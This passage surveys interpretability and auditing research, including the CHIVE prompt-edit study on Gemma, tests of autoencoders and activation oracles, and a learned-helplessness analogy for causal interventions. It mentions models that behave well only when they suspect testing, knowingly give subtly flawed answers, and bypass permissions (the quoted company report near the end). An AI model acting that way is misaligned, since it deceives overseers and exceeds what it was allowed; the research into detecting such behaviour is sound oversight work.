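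Having the model write the user's messages did work. It produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different laboratories. The investigator found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model had supplied a trigger that the researchers would not have thought of. They were lucky that training had left the trigger in what the model expected users to say, and a trigger that arose in some other way might not appear in the messages it writes.

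### Predicting what an edit will do

Researchers put the behaviours into AuditBench's models, but in *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that models had picked up in ordinary training. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 replies to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and has a language model look for anything unexpected. To find the cause, an AI investigator then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and samples another 30 replies after each. A complete investigation costs one or two dollars.

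In one of their examples, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a line of code:

Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min

With max set to 10 and min to 2, the code produces whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the upper limit as 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator changed the names "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 reply in 30 was wrong. Gemma had evidently relied on the usual meanings of the names instead of working out the arithmetic.

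With 30 replies on each side, the standard error of a difference between two rates near 50 per cent is 13 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as effective only if it moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as ineffective only if it moved it by at most 15, and they set aside the edits in between. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses the same pipeline to produce training data, but with ten replies on each side, which raises the standard error to 22 points.

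They then used these results to test three tools for reading a model's internal activity: the sparse autoencoder, the activation oracle, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes the activity at a chosen token in ordinary English. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some cases, it could also consult one of the tools up to five times.

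The score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that worked than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the results were as follows:

| What the predictor could see | Score |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
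| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

Reading the target model's internals didn't improve the predictions. It also didn't help with a second target model or when GPT-5.5 made the predictions, and it made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions worse. Karvonen and colleagues also had another model adjust the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this brought no improvement.

The tools did change some of the predictor's verdicts. With the natural-language autoencoder, the predictor changed its verdict on 16 per cent of the edits that worked and 10 per cent of those that didn't, mostly towards "no effect". As a result, its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that worked and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on those that didn't. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the conversation,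 but almost never connected the two. A judge found a statement that one thing caused the other in the descriptions for only three of the 479 edits that worked.

Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses for other experiments to test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older models that could not have read about the cases and asked for the five most likely causes. In each case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. Four cases are very few, and someone who already knows the cause of a behaviour can more easily describe it in a way that hints at the answer. Still, the results raise the question of what the tool added.

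A plausible explanation for the difference from the auditing games is that implanting a behaviour through narrow training tends to leave a concept active in the model that is unrelated to the conversation. An investigator can look for concepts that are active but absent from the text. In the CHIVE cases, the cause was in the prompt itself, such as the names "max" and "min", so there was no such concept to find.

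#### How much the result shows

In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues caution that their test is a stand-in for the situations where people need these tools. Anyone who can sample from the model could get the right answers by making the edits, so nobody would use internal readings to predict them. Companies turn to such readings when they have no edit that would answer their question. The behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. Each had to occur in at least 30 per cent of replies and have a cause that a clean edit could isolate, which excludes rare misconduct.

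Marks, who supervised the project, comments on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the same work, that a test built from prompt edits inherently favours behavioural methods. He had thought the tools might help and lowered his opinion of them when they didn't, but he expected them to be more useful in other cases. One example is a model that refrains from serious harm because it suspects it is being tested, but doesn't write this down. A researcher would want to make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model still refrains, but it is very hard to stage a convincing opportunity to kill someone. Another example is a model that knowingly gives an answer with a flaw too subtle for any human to spot.

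These are reasonable cases in which to look for the value of mechanistic access, but nobody can easily check whether a tool is right about them. A tool's poor record on questions with known answers should therefore somewhat reduce our trust in its results here.

Asking a model to predict its own behaviour may not make up for the lack of inside access, even though only the model has its own internal activity to draw on. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict how edits would change Qwen's behaviour, and then trained both to predict Llama's. Both got much better with training, but neither predicted itself better than the other model did. This suggests that a model trained to forecast its own behaviour does so as an attentive outsider would. Karvonen and colleagues note that a different experiment with the same two models, on the narrower question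 of whether a hint changed an answer, did find an advantage for self-prediction.

### Reading a mechanism and changing it

Karvonen and colleagues let their predictors read the model's activity but not alter it, because altering it might come close to running the experiment instead of forecasting its result. One of their failures shows how an accurate reading can still mislead. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The natural-language autoencoder described activity related to examples of famous streamers. This was accurate, since xQc is a famous streamer, but the predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity. The name "xqc" was already in the prompt, as the default setting of a different tool. When the investigator replaced it with a made-up name, the behaviour went away.

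In a famous case from animal research, changing the inside of the animal settled a question that behaviour could not. In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier reported that dogs that had received shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape from shocks they could have ended. Schulz and Scheuber recount how two explanations of this "learned helplessness" remained equally well supported for decades. One is that the animal learns that nothing it does makes a difference, so it stops trying. The other is that passivity is the normal response to prolonged shock, and an animal that can end the shocks learns that it has control, which suppresses the passivity. Both explanations predict that animals without control will be passive and animals with control will not, so the results of every experiment that only varied the shocks fit both.

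The two theories differ about a rat that can control its shocks. If helplessness is learned, this rat never learns it and has nothing to suppress. If passivity is the default, something in the rat's brain must suppress it, and the second theory holds that part of the prefrontal cortex does this. Amat and colleagues temporarily silenced that region while rats were ending their shocks by turning a wheel. A day later, in a new task, these rats were as passive as rats that had never had any control. Based on this and later studies, Maier and Seligman accepted that their original explanation had been backwards.

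This is the kind of physiological evidence that Anderson had in mind, and getting it took an intervention. A recording from the same region would probably not have settled which explanation was right. More activity in rats with control could mean that the region was suppressing passivity, or just that it was involved in turning the wheel. Amat and colleagues still relied on behaviour to see what the silencing had done. They needed to compare the rats with others that had never had control, using a task in which passive and active rats would behave differently.

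They also had to rule out the possibility that silencing part of the brain just makes a rat bad at everything. Rats with that part silenced learned to turn the wheel as usual, which counts against this. Schulz and Scheuber treat an edit to a model's weights or activity as the machine counterpart of a lesion, and they ask for a similar check that the model's unrelated abilities are intact. Even then, an intervention may remove more than its target, as when suppressing a model's evaluation awareness also removes some of its ordinary caution.

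When rival explanations fit a language model's behaviour equally well, an experimenter can often decide between them without examining the model's internals, because she can vary its history and situation in many more ways than Seligman and Maier could with their dogs. Researchers have already distinguished confusion from misconduct in several models by editing scenarios. But the experimenter needs an edit for which the rival explanations predict different behaviour, and sometimes no realistic one exists. She may then have to intervene on the model's internal activity, which requires a theory that specifies where to intervene and which results would count against it.

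Companies' reports on new models often interpret a model's internal activity without testing whether that activity causes the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues give as one example the claim that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This is reassuring only if the model would have left the permissions alone had it not viewed the bypass as legitimate, and a description of its activity can't establish that. They recommend treating such causal claims as no more than suggestive, and testing them where possible by changing the prompt or the activity to see whether the model acts differently.
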